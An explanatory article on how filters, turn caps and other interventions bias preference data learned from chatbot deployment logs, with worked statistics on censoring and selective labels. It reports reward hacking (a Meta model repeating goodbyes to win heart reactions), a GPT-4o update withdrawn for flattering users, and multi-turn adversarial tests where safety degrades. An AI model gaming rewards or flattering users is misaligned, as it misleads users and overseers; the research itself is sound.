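# Biases in learning alignment preferences from deployment logs shaped by earlier interventions

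## What are deployment logs, and how do they become preference training data?

A deployment log is the stored record of real users' conversations with a released AI model, together with any feedback those users gave. Developers of chat assistants and coding agents use these logs for purposes including preference training, which adjusts a language model to produce replies people prefer. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which paid annotators usually compare replies under written guidelines and the developer trains the model to produce replies like the ones they chose. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, argue that annotators often misjudge what ordinary users want. Developers can use logs to learn from those users directly.

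A deployment log records a model being used inside a product. The developer adds filters, limits and interface choices around the model. These additions, called interventions, change what happens in a conversation or what the developer stores of it.

### One conversation, from message to training example

In an invented example, a nurse asks a chat assistant for the highest daily dose of a common painkiller that a patient with weak kidneys can take. The product puts a system prompt before her question. These standing instructions, which she does not see, tell the model to keep answers short and be careful with medicine. The model drafts a reply with a figure in milligrams. Before she sees it, a filter, which is a separate classifier that scores text for risk, flags the dose, and the product instead shows a stock message advising her to consult a professional. She types that she is a nurse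 on a kidney ward and needs the number. The model drafts another reply, which passes the filter, and she taps the thumbs-up and closes the window.

If the company stores only what appeared on screen, it loses the first draft, which is the only evidence of whether the model initially got the dose right.

Developers then clean the data. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a full production pipeline at Meta for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Safety classifiers reject unsafe prompts and replies during the chat, and a further pass strips unsafe and private material from the stored traffic. A clustering step prunes prompts that closely resemble one another. Resampling then adjusts the mix so that first turns make up at least 10% of the samples and no character supplies more than 3% of the conversations. In a pipeline like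 this, the nurse's exchange would have to pass safety filters both during the chat and in storage, and then be kept in the sampling.

The remaining data can be used for training in more than one way. Her thumbs-up can become a label on the second reply. Or the team can discard the logged reply and keep only the prefix, the conversation before it. In CharacterFlywheel, software generates several new replies to each logged prefix, scores them, and keeps the best one if its score clears a threshold. Annotators also rank alternative replies to logged prefixes. Even when the logged replies are discarded, the log determines which situations the next model is trained on.

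### What counts as feedback

Explicit feedback is a judgement the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs up or down, an emoji, or a choice between two replies. *compar:IA* (2026) describes the French government's comparison site, where visitors see answers from two unnamed models side by side and can react to individual messages and vote for the better conversation overall.

Implicit feedback is user behaviour that somebody later interprets as a judgement. For example, users correct the assistant, rephrase the question or leave, and in a coding tool they keep or delete an edit. Most of this behaviour is ambiguous, especially leaving, because satisfied users leave and so do users who have given up. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations.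 They found praise in only 1.25% of these messages, which they attribute to satisfied users tending to stop writing.

Explicit signals can also mislead. Nie and colleagues trained classifiers to predict five user signals, including a thumbs-up, a "love" emoji and whether the user writes again within ten minutes. They used only two, the thumbs-up and whether the user continues, and only to help rank candidate training replies. The signals were misleading as direct training targets. Users rarely gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question and saved it for the concrete answer that followed, so a model trained to predict thumbs-ups favoured long answers over clarifying questions. Thumbs-ups were also concentrated at the end of conversations, where thanks and flattery are common, and the classifiers put too much weight on the user's mood in earlier turns. The nurse's thumbs-up may likewise reflect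 relief at getting past the stock message as much as the quality of the second answer.

### From choices to a score

To train on preferences, developers usually build a reward model, a second model that predicts which replies people prefer and then scores the assistant's output during training. The common recipe, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives step by step, starts from the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. Each reply y to a prompt x has a hidden strength, which one can write as e raised to a score r(x, y). The probability that a judge prefers reply A to reply B is A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. Dividing top and bottom by A's strength leaves

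P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training looks for scores that make the choices on record as probable as possible. For one comparison, with y⁺ the reply the person chose and y⁻ the one they rejected, the loss to minimise is

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ).

The loss is 0.69 if the reward model scores the two replies equally, 0.13 if it scores the chosen reply two points higher, and 2.13 if it scores the chosen reply two points lower. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so a score is meaningful only when compared with that of another reply to the same prompt. Developers then train the assistant to produce high-scoring replies, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behavior.

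*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name that drops the separate reward model and trains the assistant directly on the pairs. It replaces each score with β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ), where π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen reference copy and β is a constant. It uses the same comparisons as training with a reward model, so a reply missing from the pairs is missing for both methods.

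Ordinary logs contain few pairs of compared replies, because most users see one reply at a time. Developers can instead train a classifier to predict whether a reply got a positive reaction. Han and colleagues tested this approach on a public dataset of annotator comparisons. They kept one random reply from each pair, labelled it good or bad, and trained a reward model on these single replies. It was only about 3% less accurate at ranking replies than a model trained on whole pairs. This is reassuring about the loss function, but it leaves open the harder problem of missing feedback, since every example in the test had an annotator's label and almost no users of a real product rate replies.

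### The logging policy and what it could have shown

The replies in the nurse's log came from the logging policy, which is the model together with all the interventions around it. Suppose that, for her first message, the model drafts an exact dose 60% of the time and a general caution 40% of the time, and that the filter blocks nine in ten dose drafts. Users who send that message then see the dose 6% of the time, the caution 40% and the stock message 54%. These figures are propensities, the probabilities that a given reply appears. An analyst who used the model's 60% as the propensity of the dose reply would overestimate it by a factor of ten.

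Replies also have a propensity to receive feedback. Han and colleagues report that about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages get a "Love" reaction. The nurse's question, asked 100,000 times, would yield 6,000 visible dose replies, and at that rate about six of them would get a "Love" reaction.

If the filter is tightened to block every dose draft, the propensity falls to zero and the reply leaves the support, the set of replies and situations the logging policy could have produced. A longer log does not help, because users cannot react to a reply they never see. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that in language the requirement that every reply be in the support constantly fails, since any dataset covers only a small fraction of possible texts. Reward models instead rely on features that many texts share, such as tone, length or correctness,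 which works only if those features appear in enough combinations. If detailed medical answers never appear, a reward model can learn what people think of detail from cooking questions and what they think of caution from medical ones, but it has no direct evidence about detail in medicine.

A confounder is a factor that influences both which reply a user received and how that user judged it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give an example similar to the nurse. Medical experts ask about niche topics, which draw replies full of jargon, and experts also like such replies more than other people do. Pooling everyone's ratings would therefore make jargon look popular in general. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) gives an example from coding tools, where the difficulty of a codebase may affect both which assistant a developer uses and whether the resulting patch works. A raw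 comparison of two assistants' success rates would then partly compare easy projects with hard ones.

Selection bias is the error that arises when recorded cases differ systematically from unrecorded ones. Some users who received the stock message explained themselves, got an answer and gave a thumbs-up. Others closed the window without leaving a rating. Averaging the ratings would therefore overstate how satisfied users were with the product.

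Interventions act at different points along the nurse's path:

| Intervention | Where it acts | What it does to the record |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Before the draft | Shifts which drafts are likely |
| Input filter | Between message and draft | Stops the exchange before a draft exists |
| Reroute | Between message and draft | Puts another model's reply in the log |
| Output filter | Between draft and display | Swaps the draft for a stock message |
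| Interface change | Between display and reaction | Alters who reacts, and to what |
| Turn cap | Before the user's next message | Ends the conversation |
| Training-data filter | After storage | Deletes exchanges that did happen |

### Meta's "Love" reactions

Han and colleagues carried out the whole process on the Meta AI chatbot, where users can press and hold a message to give it a heart. They chose hearts over thumbs ratings partly because hearts tracked retention best: users whose first-day share of hearts was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in their second week. They then built a dataset of a million logged replies, oversampled so that 10% had a heart, and trained a reward model, P[Love], to predict whether a reply would get one. Every reply without a heart counted as a negative example. Since 999 in 1,000 messages get no heart, the negative examples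 include bad replies, decent ones, and any reply to a user who never uses emoji.

The model predicted heart reactions very well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average P[Love] score on a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of heart reactions measured in live tests.

Next they trained three versions of the assistant with the same weights for a helpfulness reward and a safety reward, but with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on P[Love]. In a live test with random assignment and at least a million prompts per version, the 0.1 weight raised the rate of Love reactions by 9.7% over the baseline, and the 0.3 weight raised it by 28%. The 28% increase took the rate from 0.1% to 0.128% of messages, or 28 more Love reactions per 100,000 replies. The significance test treats each prompt as independent, although the same person may send many, so the 9.7%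 increase is probably less certain than its p-value of 0.034 suggests. The 28% increase is large enough that this problem doesn't put it in doubt.

The strongest setting also produced reward hacking, where a model finds a shortcut to a higher score. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people tend to give hearts as they leave. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% in the baseline to 2.0% and 2.8% in the two trained versions, and the strongest version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who had typed gibberish. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the average helpfulness score fell from 1.53 in the baseline to 1.46 and 1.28.

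Two less prominent findings matter more for what can be learned from a log. P[Love] sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users seldom send a heart after a refusal, and removing unsafe examples from its training data barely helped. It was also poor at telling factual replies from false ones. The hearts were concentrated in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and a reward model trained on them learned mostly about warmth. Han and colleagues acknowledge this and advise against using P[Love] without separate checks on safety and factual accuracy.

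Cursor also trains its coding tool on data from live use. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train its 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it withdrew because the model flattered users.

### Learning from what users type next

Users rarely leave hearts, but they often correct the model. Jin, Xu and colleagues classified 26.5% of WildChat user messages as renewed attempts at an earlier request that included some feedback, and after the fifth turn the share was 83%. Their category is broad. One of their examples is a user who asks what hoods mean in a fictional world and then how its social classes see them, which looks to me like plain curiosity.

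In its simpler form, their method has a model use each such message to rewrite the previous reply, then trains on the pair, with the rewrite as the preferred reply. (A second form scores fresh replies against a summary of the user's past preferences.) An AI judge compared the results with ChatGPT's original replies. The starting model, Llama-3.1-8B, won 32.5% of the time before training and 52.0% after training on rewrites, or 54.9% with a summary of the user's tastes in the prompt. A control that rewrote the replies without seeing any feedback reached 46.3%, so the follow-up messages account for about six points of the roughly twenty-point gain. Without heavy filtering, most of the gain disappeared.

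In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) use people's follow-up messages to train a model, without rewrites. They show the model the user's next message and recompute the probability of each word in its earlier reply. Suppose a user demands a bare yes or no, gets "YES, water is wet", and complains. Given the complaint, the extra words become less probable, so training makes the model less likely to produce them. Training also reinforces any words that become more probable. The signal for each word (strictly, each token) is its log probability with the follow-up minus its log probability without it. An irrelevant follow-up barely changes the probabilities, so it has little effect on training.

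Training on 14,000 WildChat conversations, chosen for the feedback they contain, raised the open model Qwen3-8B from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic test of reply quality, and brought small gains on the other benchmarks. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on hard maths and coding prompts. The replies in the log came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Nobody outside OpenAI has those models' word probabilities, so the researchers could not correct for the difference between those models and the one in training, and they acknowledge that this biases the objective. They also warn that the method cannot distinguish a fair complaint from a user's attempt to talk the model out of its safety rules.

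Both methods can learn from an assistant response only if the user sent another message after it. Kleine Buening and colleagues started from about 20,000 conversations and set aside about 6,000 that had no follow-up. Jin, Xu and colleagues dropped every conversation longer than ten turns to keep the data focused, though users correct the assistant most in late turns. Another team could reverse these choices because the full logs still exist. A filter or turn cap in the live product makes the same kind of cut before anything is logged, so the missing data can't be restored. A model trained on the nurse's conversation gets no signal about whether her first draft contained a dangerous dose or a correct one. Before asking what any such dataset teaches, it is therefore worth asking which failures have been excluded from it.

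## What does a limit on conversation length remove from the record?

A limit on conversation length removes everything that would have happened after it, which can include a large share of a product's failures. The best-documented case is Bing Chat, which Microsoft opened to a limited group of testers in February 2023. *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies Microsoft had not intended. Microsoft suspected that long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model copied its users' tone. The company expected that most people would never run into these problems, and 71% of testers had given the AI's answers a thumbs-up.

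Days later Microsoft limited each session to 5 turns and each user to 50 turns a day, where a turn is one question and one reply. The company said in its announcement, *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, that the vast majority of users found their answers within 5 turns and only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages. After the fifth turn users had to start a new topic, and the product cleared the context, which is the earlier conversation that the model reads before each reply.

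Those two figures measure how long people talked, not how often the long chats went wrong. In a follow-up post, *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions*, Microsoft explained that it had acted on "a handful of cases" and that internal testing would not typically turn up such long sessions. The public preview was meant to find unusual cases, but the cap ended the long chats that had revealed the problem.

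Users asked for longer chats, and Microsoft raised the limit to 6 turns within a week. By early March it was 8, apart from a day when it fell back to 6 by mistake, according to the news site OnMSFT. It then rose to 10 turns on March 8, 15 on March 14 and 20 in late March, according to Huculak (2023) in *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits*. On June 1 it reached 30 turns a session and 300 a day, as reported in Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns*. A log covering those months mixes seven limits, and anyone who pools its chats needs to know which limit applied to each.

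The cap also removes useful preference-training data from conversations that never failed. Under a 5-turn cap, a logged prefix contains at most four finished exchanges, so a pipeline like Meta's, which generates new replies to logged prefixes, never trains on a sixth turn. Methods that learn from users' next messages cannot use the last reply before the cap, because no user message follows it. They also lose all the later turns, where WildChat users corrected the assistant most.

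### How 1% of conversations can hold a third of the failures

Suppose the risk of failure is 0.2% a turn for the first five turns and 3% a turn after that. Suppose also that out of 1,000 conversations, 990 last 5 turns and 10 last 25 turns (50 messages). The 990 short conversations produce about 10 failures. Each long conversation has a 46% chance of failing, so the 10 long ones produce between four and five. The long conversations are 1% of the total but account for about a third of the failures.

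The risk at a given turn, among conversations that have reached that turn without failing, is called the hazard. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, applied this idea from medical statistics to chatbots. If T is the turn of the first failure, the hazard at turn t is

h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t),

and the probability of getting past turn t without a failure, called survival, is

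S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

Suppose the risks are the same but every user wants 15 turns. Survival to turn 5 is 0.998⁵, or 0.990, and survival to turn 15 is 0.990 × 0.97¹⁰, or 0.730. Without a cap, 27% of conversations fail. With a 5-turn cap, the developer sees 1.0% fail. An analyst who assumes the early risk continues through the missing turns would predict 3.0% at 15 turns, about a ninth of the actual rate.

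### Censoring and the Kaplan-Meier estimator

A conversation that reaches the cap without failing is censored, meaning that observation stopped before a failure could occur. It still provides evidence of five turns without a failure, so discarding it would be wasteful, but counting it as a 15-turn success would be wrong.

The standard tool for such data is the Kaplan-Meier estimator, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958. At each turn, the analyst counts the conversations still running (n) and how many of them fail for the first time at that turn (d). The estimated hazard is d/n, and estimated survival is the product of (1 − d/n) over all turns so far. A censored conversation counts in n for as long as it lasts and then drops out.

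Suppose 10,000 conversations have the same risks and no cap. About 100 fail in the first five turns. Another 8,900 then end because the users have what they came for. The other 1,000 continue toward turn 15, and about 263 of those fail. In total, 363 conversations fail, or 3.6%. The Kaplan-Meier estimate of survival is 0.990 × 0.737, or 0.730. This means a 27% chance of failure by turn 15, the same as in the previous example, even though only a tenth of the users stayed.

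The 3.6% is the failure rate of the product as people use it, and the 27% is the risk in a conversation that lasts 15 turns. The 27% is accurate only if the people who left at turn 5 would have faced the same risks as those who stayed. This is doubtful in Bing's case, because Microsoft noticed that some testers were using the chatbot for "social entertainment", and those people probably behaved differently at turn 15 from someone comparing train times.

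A cap that applies to everyone is a much worse problem, because no conversations reach turn 6. The estimated hazard there is 0/0, and the survival curve stops at turn 5 with 99% surviving. Unless the analyst adds assumptions, the failure rate by turn 15 could be anything from 1% to 100%. Collecting ten times as many capped conversations would make the lower bound more precise but would not reduce the upper bound.

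### Does the risk really change with length?

The jump from 0.2% to 3% is invented, but several recent experiments have measured how failure rates change over a conversation. *TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) tested each of eight models on 500 medical scenarios of three turns each. In the first message, the user describes a serious condition, such as a dental abscess with facial swelling, says they plan to treat it without a doctor, and asks for help with medication. In two fixed follow-ups, the user pursues the same aim in different words, for instance by asking what doctors usually prescribe. An AI judge labelled a reply unsafe if it gave advice that would help the user carry out the plan, and two physicians checked a sample of 400 conversations.

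The share of unsafe replies was 26.4% at the first turn, 63.0% at the second and 53.1% at the third. At least one reply was unsafe in 71.6% of conversations. A record that stopped after one turn would have missed most of these failures and given a misleading ranking of the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was unsafe less often than GPT-5.4 Mini at the first turn (25.8% against 33.8%), but 96.2% of its conversations that began safely later turned unsafe, compared with 70.9% for GPT-5.4 Mini.

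The hazard follows a different path from the share of unsafe replies. Of the 2,915 conversations with a safe first reply, 1,565 had their first unsafe reply at the second turn, a hazard of 53.7%. Of the remaining 1,350, 224 had their first unsafe reply at the third turn, a hazard of 16.6%. The hazard may have fallen so steeply because the conversations most likely to fail had already done so. The wording of the follow-up also mattered, so the turn number is partly a proxy for what users tend to ask by then. Among conversations that began safely, follow-ups about what other people take drew unsafe second replies 79.9% of the time, compared with 21.5% for follow-ups about getting the drug from a pharmacy.

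Salmani and Lewis (2026) studied much longer conversations in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*. They tested three open-weight models on two harmful requests, one medical and one about building a weapon. A second copy of each model played a user who would not give up, and a safety classifier, Llama Guard 4, judged every reply. For short conversations, they had each side produce two possible messages at each step and explored every branch of the resulting tree. For long ones, they sampled 2,500 conversations for each combination of model and request.

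Between 85% and 100% of first replies were safe. By the sixth reply the range was 38% to 61%, and by the fifty-first it was 15% to 44%. A 5-turn cap would have left only part of the early fall in the record. These figures are shares of all replies at each depth, and conversations continued after an unsafe reply, so they can't be read as hazard rates. The design also can't separate the effect of length from the effect of what builds up in the context. A model's earlier concessions stay there, and Salmani and Lewis suggest that these may make the next concession easier.

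Li and colleagues studied factual answers rather than safety. They asked nine models 700 exam-style questions, kept the conversations that began with a correct answer, and followed up with up to eight challenges, such as a false claim that experts disagree. They counted a conversation as failed at the first wrong answer. In a held-out test set, 88 of 140 conversations failed, on average at the 5.7th challenge, so a 5-turn cap would have hidden many of the failures. Sudden changes of subject between consecutive user messages were associated with a much higher risk of failure; for GPT-4o, the estimated hazard was about 4.7 times as high. Their finding that slow, cumulative drift protects a conversation calls for more caution, because a conversation that fails early has had less time to accumulate drift. They also define their high-risk group elsewhere as the conversations with the most cumulative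 drift, which seems to conflict with this finding.

None of these experiments gives a failure rate for ordinary users. Jamil and Schmitt state that their rates measure vulnerability under the test, not real-world prevalence, and Salmani and Lewis do not estimate how common the decline is. The simulated users never get bored, accept a refusal or see a doctor. To estimate a product's failure rate from these results, a developer would need to know how many real users persist in the same way, and a cap on conversation length keeps that number out of the record too.

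Some evidence comes from a deployed product. The news report *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* quotes an August 2025 post in which OpenAI admitted that in long exchanges "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". OpenAI's example was a chatbot that correctly points to a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, gives an answer that breaks its rules. The company was still working on the problem in May 2026, when *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* announced updates for risks that emerge over time.

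Better training may make a cap more misleading. In *SaFeR-Steer*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained image-and-text models on artificial dialogues of up to ten turns, with an AI attacker that adapted to each reply. The larger model's average safety score on multi-turn tests rose from 24.7 to 64.9, and the remaining failures shifted to later turns. Part of the improvement in a log capped at five turns would then come from failures moving past the cap.

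### Stops that depend on the conversation

A fixed cap ends calm and heated chats at the same turn. Other stops depend on what is happening in the conversation, as when a user gives up after a third useless answer or the model ends the chat. In August 2025 Anthropic introduced a feature that lets Claude do the latter, described in *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations*. Claude can close a chat as a last resort, when a user persists with abuse or harmful requests after several attempts to redirect them, or when the user asks it to. Anthropic expected this only in extreme cases, but those are the persistent, hostile conversations in which Salmani and Lewis saw safety decline. The feature may therefore remove a larger share of late failures than of all conversations.

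If a conversation's chance of being stopped is related to its chance of failing, statisticians call the censoring informative. Informative censoring biases the estimates even for turns that the developer can see. Suppose 1,000 chats are about to reach turn 4, where the hazard is 1% for the 800 calm ones and 10% for the 200 heated ones. If all of them continue, 28 fail, a hazard of 2.8%. If a monitor instead ends 150 of the heated chats just before turn 4, 13 of the remaining 850 fail, a hazard of 1.5%. The apparent risk nearly halves, although the model's replies are no better.

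Li and colleagues built a monitor that a company could use in this way. After each turn, it estimates how likely the model is to fail within the next two. In their test set, it raised an alert before the failure in 76% of the failing conversations, and it raised one in 19% of those that never failed. They ran it only on finished conversations, but if each alert had ended the chat, about 21 failures would have remained in the log instead of 88, and the failure rate would have dropped from 63% to 15%. Those 21 would have been an unrepresentative sample of failures, because they were the ones the monitor missed. A reward model trained on that log would learn nothing from the more predictable failures.

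Users who leave on their own can bias the record in either direction. If frustrated users quit, the late turns come mostly from satisfied users, and the product looks safer than it is. Long conversations can also look riskier than they would be for a typical user, if people leave once they have an answer and mostly those still struggling remain.

### What censoring weights can repair

Inverse-probability-of-censoring weights can correct for informative stops under some conditions. For each chat i that is still running at turn t, the analyst estimates G, the probability that a chat with the same history would have got that far without being stopped. The chat then counts as 1/G chats:

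weighted hazard at t = (sum of 1/G over chats that fail at t) ÷ (sum of 1/G over chats still running at t).

In the example, each heated chat had a 50 in 200 chance of continuing, so G is 0.25 and each of the 50 survivors counts four times. Together they represent all 200 heated chats, and their 5 failures count as 20. Calm chats have a weight of 1. The weighted hazard is (8 + 20) / (800 + 200), or 2.8%, which is correct.

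The method works only if the log contains the reasons each conversation stopped. The log can include them when an automatic monitor ends the conversation, provided the developer saves the monitor's score at every turn. They are usually missing when a user closes the window, because satisfied and disappointed users leave the same record.

The method also requires every kind of chat to have some chance of continuing. If the monitor had ended all 200 heated chats, G would be zero for them and there would be no survivors to count four times. A cap for all users creates this problem for every kind of chat. Nobody reaches turn 6, so there is nothing to weight, and the method cannot estimate what would happen beyond the cap. To learn about those turns, a developer has to let some real conversations run longer or fall back on simulated users.

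Even a fixed cap can affect the turns before it if users see it coming. Two weeks after Bing's first limit, Microsoft added a turn counter under each reply. A user with one turn left may well put three questions into one message or skip a correction. The fifth turn of a capped chat then differs from the fifth turn of an uncapped one, and censoring weights do not correct for that difference.

### When users start again

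A user's task can continue after a session reaches its limit. Bing's first limits allowed ten full sessions a day, so a person could carry on in a new chat within seconds. Suppose somebody plans a week of medication with a capped assistant. They reach the limit, paste the plan into a second chat, then a third, and then discover that a dose from the first chat was wrong. They complain in the third chat, but the faulty reply is in the first. If the developer treats each record as a separate conversation, the first looks successful and the third shows a user unhappy with a good reply.

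Restarts also change what a failure rate means. If each user who wants 15 turns splits the task into three chats of 5 turns, and a fresh context really brings the risk back down to 0.2% a turn, 3.0% of the tasks fail instead of 27%. This is a real benefit, and it was Microsoft's reason for clearing the context. But in the log, only 1.0% of conversations fail, a third of the task failure rate that users experience. If users paste in the old transcript, the higher risk may also return, and the analyst would then find late-conversation failures recorded at turn 1.

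Products can also duplicate a conversation. When Claude ends a chat, the user can immediately open a new one or edit an earlier message to start a new branch. ChatGPT has a "Branch in new chat" command, which copies the history up to a chosen message into a new thread, according to the news report *ChatGPT’s new branching feature is a good reminder that AI chatbots aren’t people*. One bad reply can then appear in several records, and a training set built from them would include it several times unless someone removes the copies. To reconstruct a task split across chats, a developer needs to store which chat each branch came from and which account opened it. If the user pasted text from one chat into another, the developer has to search for overlapping text.

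### Limits and reminders in late 2026

Recent American rules mostly concern time rather than turns. Since January 1, 2026, California's *SB 243* has required companion chatbots, which can sustain a social relationship with a user, to remind known minors to take a break at least every three hours. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) count twelve states with laws on such products in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Some of these laws require repeated notices during long conversations that the user is talking to an AI. OpenAI began showing break reminders in long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025 and describes them as a feature for all users.

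A reminder removes less from a log than a cap does, because some people ignore it and carry on. The log still contains late turns, though they come from fewer and perhaps more absorbed users. If the developer records when each reminder appeared, it can use those times to help estimate censoring weights.

On September 10, 2026, California's governor signed Adam's Law, which goes further by imposing time limits on minors' use of chatbots, according to Lecher (2026) in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. The law is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. It replaces the three-hour reminder, and most of the new duties begin on July 1, 2027, according to Eichen and Leong (2026) in *Adam's Law*. Companies will have to either determine each user's age or apply the protections to everyone.

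A company that chooses the second option will limit every user's conversations, so its log will no longer include any that run past the limit. A company that checks ages will keep its long conversations with adults and lose those with children. It could assume that the hazard at a given turn is the same for both groups, but it could no longer use its log to test that assumption for children, the users the law exists to protect.

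## What do safety filters remove from the record, and what do they leave behind?

A safety filter removes most of the harmful replies it can detect and leaves the undetected ones in the log. Unlike a turn cap, it often lets the conversation continue, so a filtered log can look complete.

Suppose a model writes 100,000 drafts, 2,000 of them harmful, and a filter stops 1,900 of the harmful ones and nothing else. The log then contains 98,100 replies, of which 100, or about 0.1%, are harmful. The model's own rate is 2%, about twenty times higher. The 0.1% correctly measures what users were exposed to, but a developer deciding what the next model should unlearn needs the 2%, which the log doesn't contain.

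The 100 harmful replies that pass the filter are also unrepresentative of the model's harmful drafts. Suppose 1,800 of the drafts are blunt and the filter stops 99% of them, while the other 200 use slang or euphemism and the filter stops 59%. The log then contains 18 blunt harmful replies and 82 that use slang or euphemism, so the second kind makes up a tenth of the harmful drafts but about four-fifths of the harmful replies in the log. A reward model trained on this log would have only 18 examples of blunt replies, the most common kind of harmful draft.

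### Selective labels

This is a case of the selective labels problem, in which outcomes exist only for the cases that a decision-maker let through. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) studied it in criminal justice, health care and insurance. If a judge refuses bail, nobody finds out what the defendant would have done after release, so a model that predicts reoffending can learn only from people whom a judge released.

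Let X be the recorded user prompt, Y whether the reply is harmful, and D = 1 if the output filter let the reply through. The data give P(Y | X, D = 1), but the analyst wants P(Y | X). The two are equal if, among replies to the same prompt, the filter's decision is independent of whether the reply is harmful. An output filter breaks this condition by design, because it evaluates the draft reply and tends to let through the safer of the possible replies to a prompt.

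*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections for selection bias often fail when earlier decisions determine which outcomes are recorded, even if the data include every factor behind those decisions. For instance, a filter that always blocks a certain kind of draft leaves no examples of it to reweight.

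The missing outcomes make a looser filter much harder to evaluate than a stricter one. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same asymmetry at a microlending company. An analyst can check whether the borrower repaid when a new system would have rejected a loan that a human officer approved, but not when the system would have approved a loan that the officer rejected, because that loan was never made.

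Suppose the filter in the example also stopped 1,000 harmless drafts, for a total of 2,900 blocked drafts. The developer considers a looser version that would pass 500 of them, along with everything the current filter passes. Users would then see between 100 and 600 harmful replies. If the developer threw the blocked drafts away, nothing in the log narrows that range. D'Amour explains a recent mathematical result of this kind, in which the width of the range is proportional to the share of cases that the live system blocked and the new one would allow.

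Lakkaraju and colleagues' remedy, called contraction, uses the differences between decision-makers. A lenient judge releases people whom a strict judge would have held, so the lenient judge's cases include more observed outcomes. A single filter with one threshold for all users provides no such differences.

Developers of chat assistants have one advantage over judges. An annotator can still read a draft that a filter blocked and decide whether it was harmful, so only the user's reaction to it is permanently missing.

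### How a dangerous topic can look safe

Some logs store the filter's stock message as if it were the model's reply. These logs record an outcome, but it is the outcome of the stock message rather than of the reply the filter blocked. The classic example of attributing an outcome to the wrong treatment comes from medicine.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) recounts a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the rest at home. One system learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Without that care they would have been at much higher risk, and a hospital that followed the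 rule might have sent them home.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, but the researchers decided not to use them on patients. They had spotted the asthma rule because they could read that system's rules, and they couldn't tell what similar patterns the networks had learned. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a readable model on 14,199 patients from the project, 1,542 of whom had died, and found the asthma pattern again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, and the researchers suspected the same cause. They could repair the asthma error by deleting one term of the model or redrawing its graph, but a reward model is a neural network and has no such term to delete.

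Similarly, a filter can make a risky topic look safe in a chat log. Suppose users ask 1,000 questions about weapons, the model writes 200 harmful drafts, and a strict filter replaces 198 of them with a stock message. The log then contains 2 harmful replies. Users also ask 1,000 questions about cooking, and the model gives 5 dangerous answers about undercooked chicken, which the filter ignores. Weapons now look safer than cooking, so a team that relaxed the filter wherever logged harmful replies were rare would start with weapons, even though the model writes far more harmful drafts on that topic.

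### Filters on the prompt

An input filter acts before the model replies. If Azure OpenAI's filter flags an app's prompt as unsafe, Microsoft returns a "400 Bad Request" error instead of a reply. The app keeps a record of the prompt and the error only if it stores failed requests as well as completed exchanges. Either way, the log doesn't show whether the model would have refused on its own, and any complaint from the user is about the error message.

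Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, illustrate how much an input filter can hide. They used Jev, a model that returns a probability for a yes-or-no judgement, to filter prompts to a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Their test included 520 blunt harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark. The language model answered 349 of them without the filter and 2 when the filter blocked every prompt scoring 0.5 or more for harmfulness.

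On XSTest, which pairs unsafe questions with safe ones that sound dangerous, such as how to choke an opponent in judo, the filter cut answers to unsafe questions from 178 of 200 to 15. Refusals of safe questions rose from 3 of 250 (1.2%) to 27 (10.8%). Any reply without a refusal phrase counted as an answer. When one of the researchers read a sample of 40 answers to harmful prompts, 34 were actually harmful. The model is tiny by current standards and probably more compliant than a commercial one, so the size of the drop won't carry over to a modern assistant.

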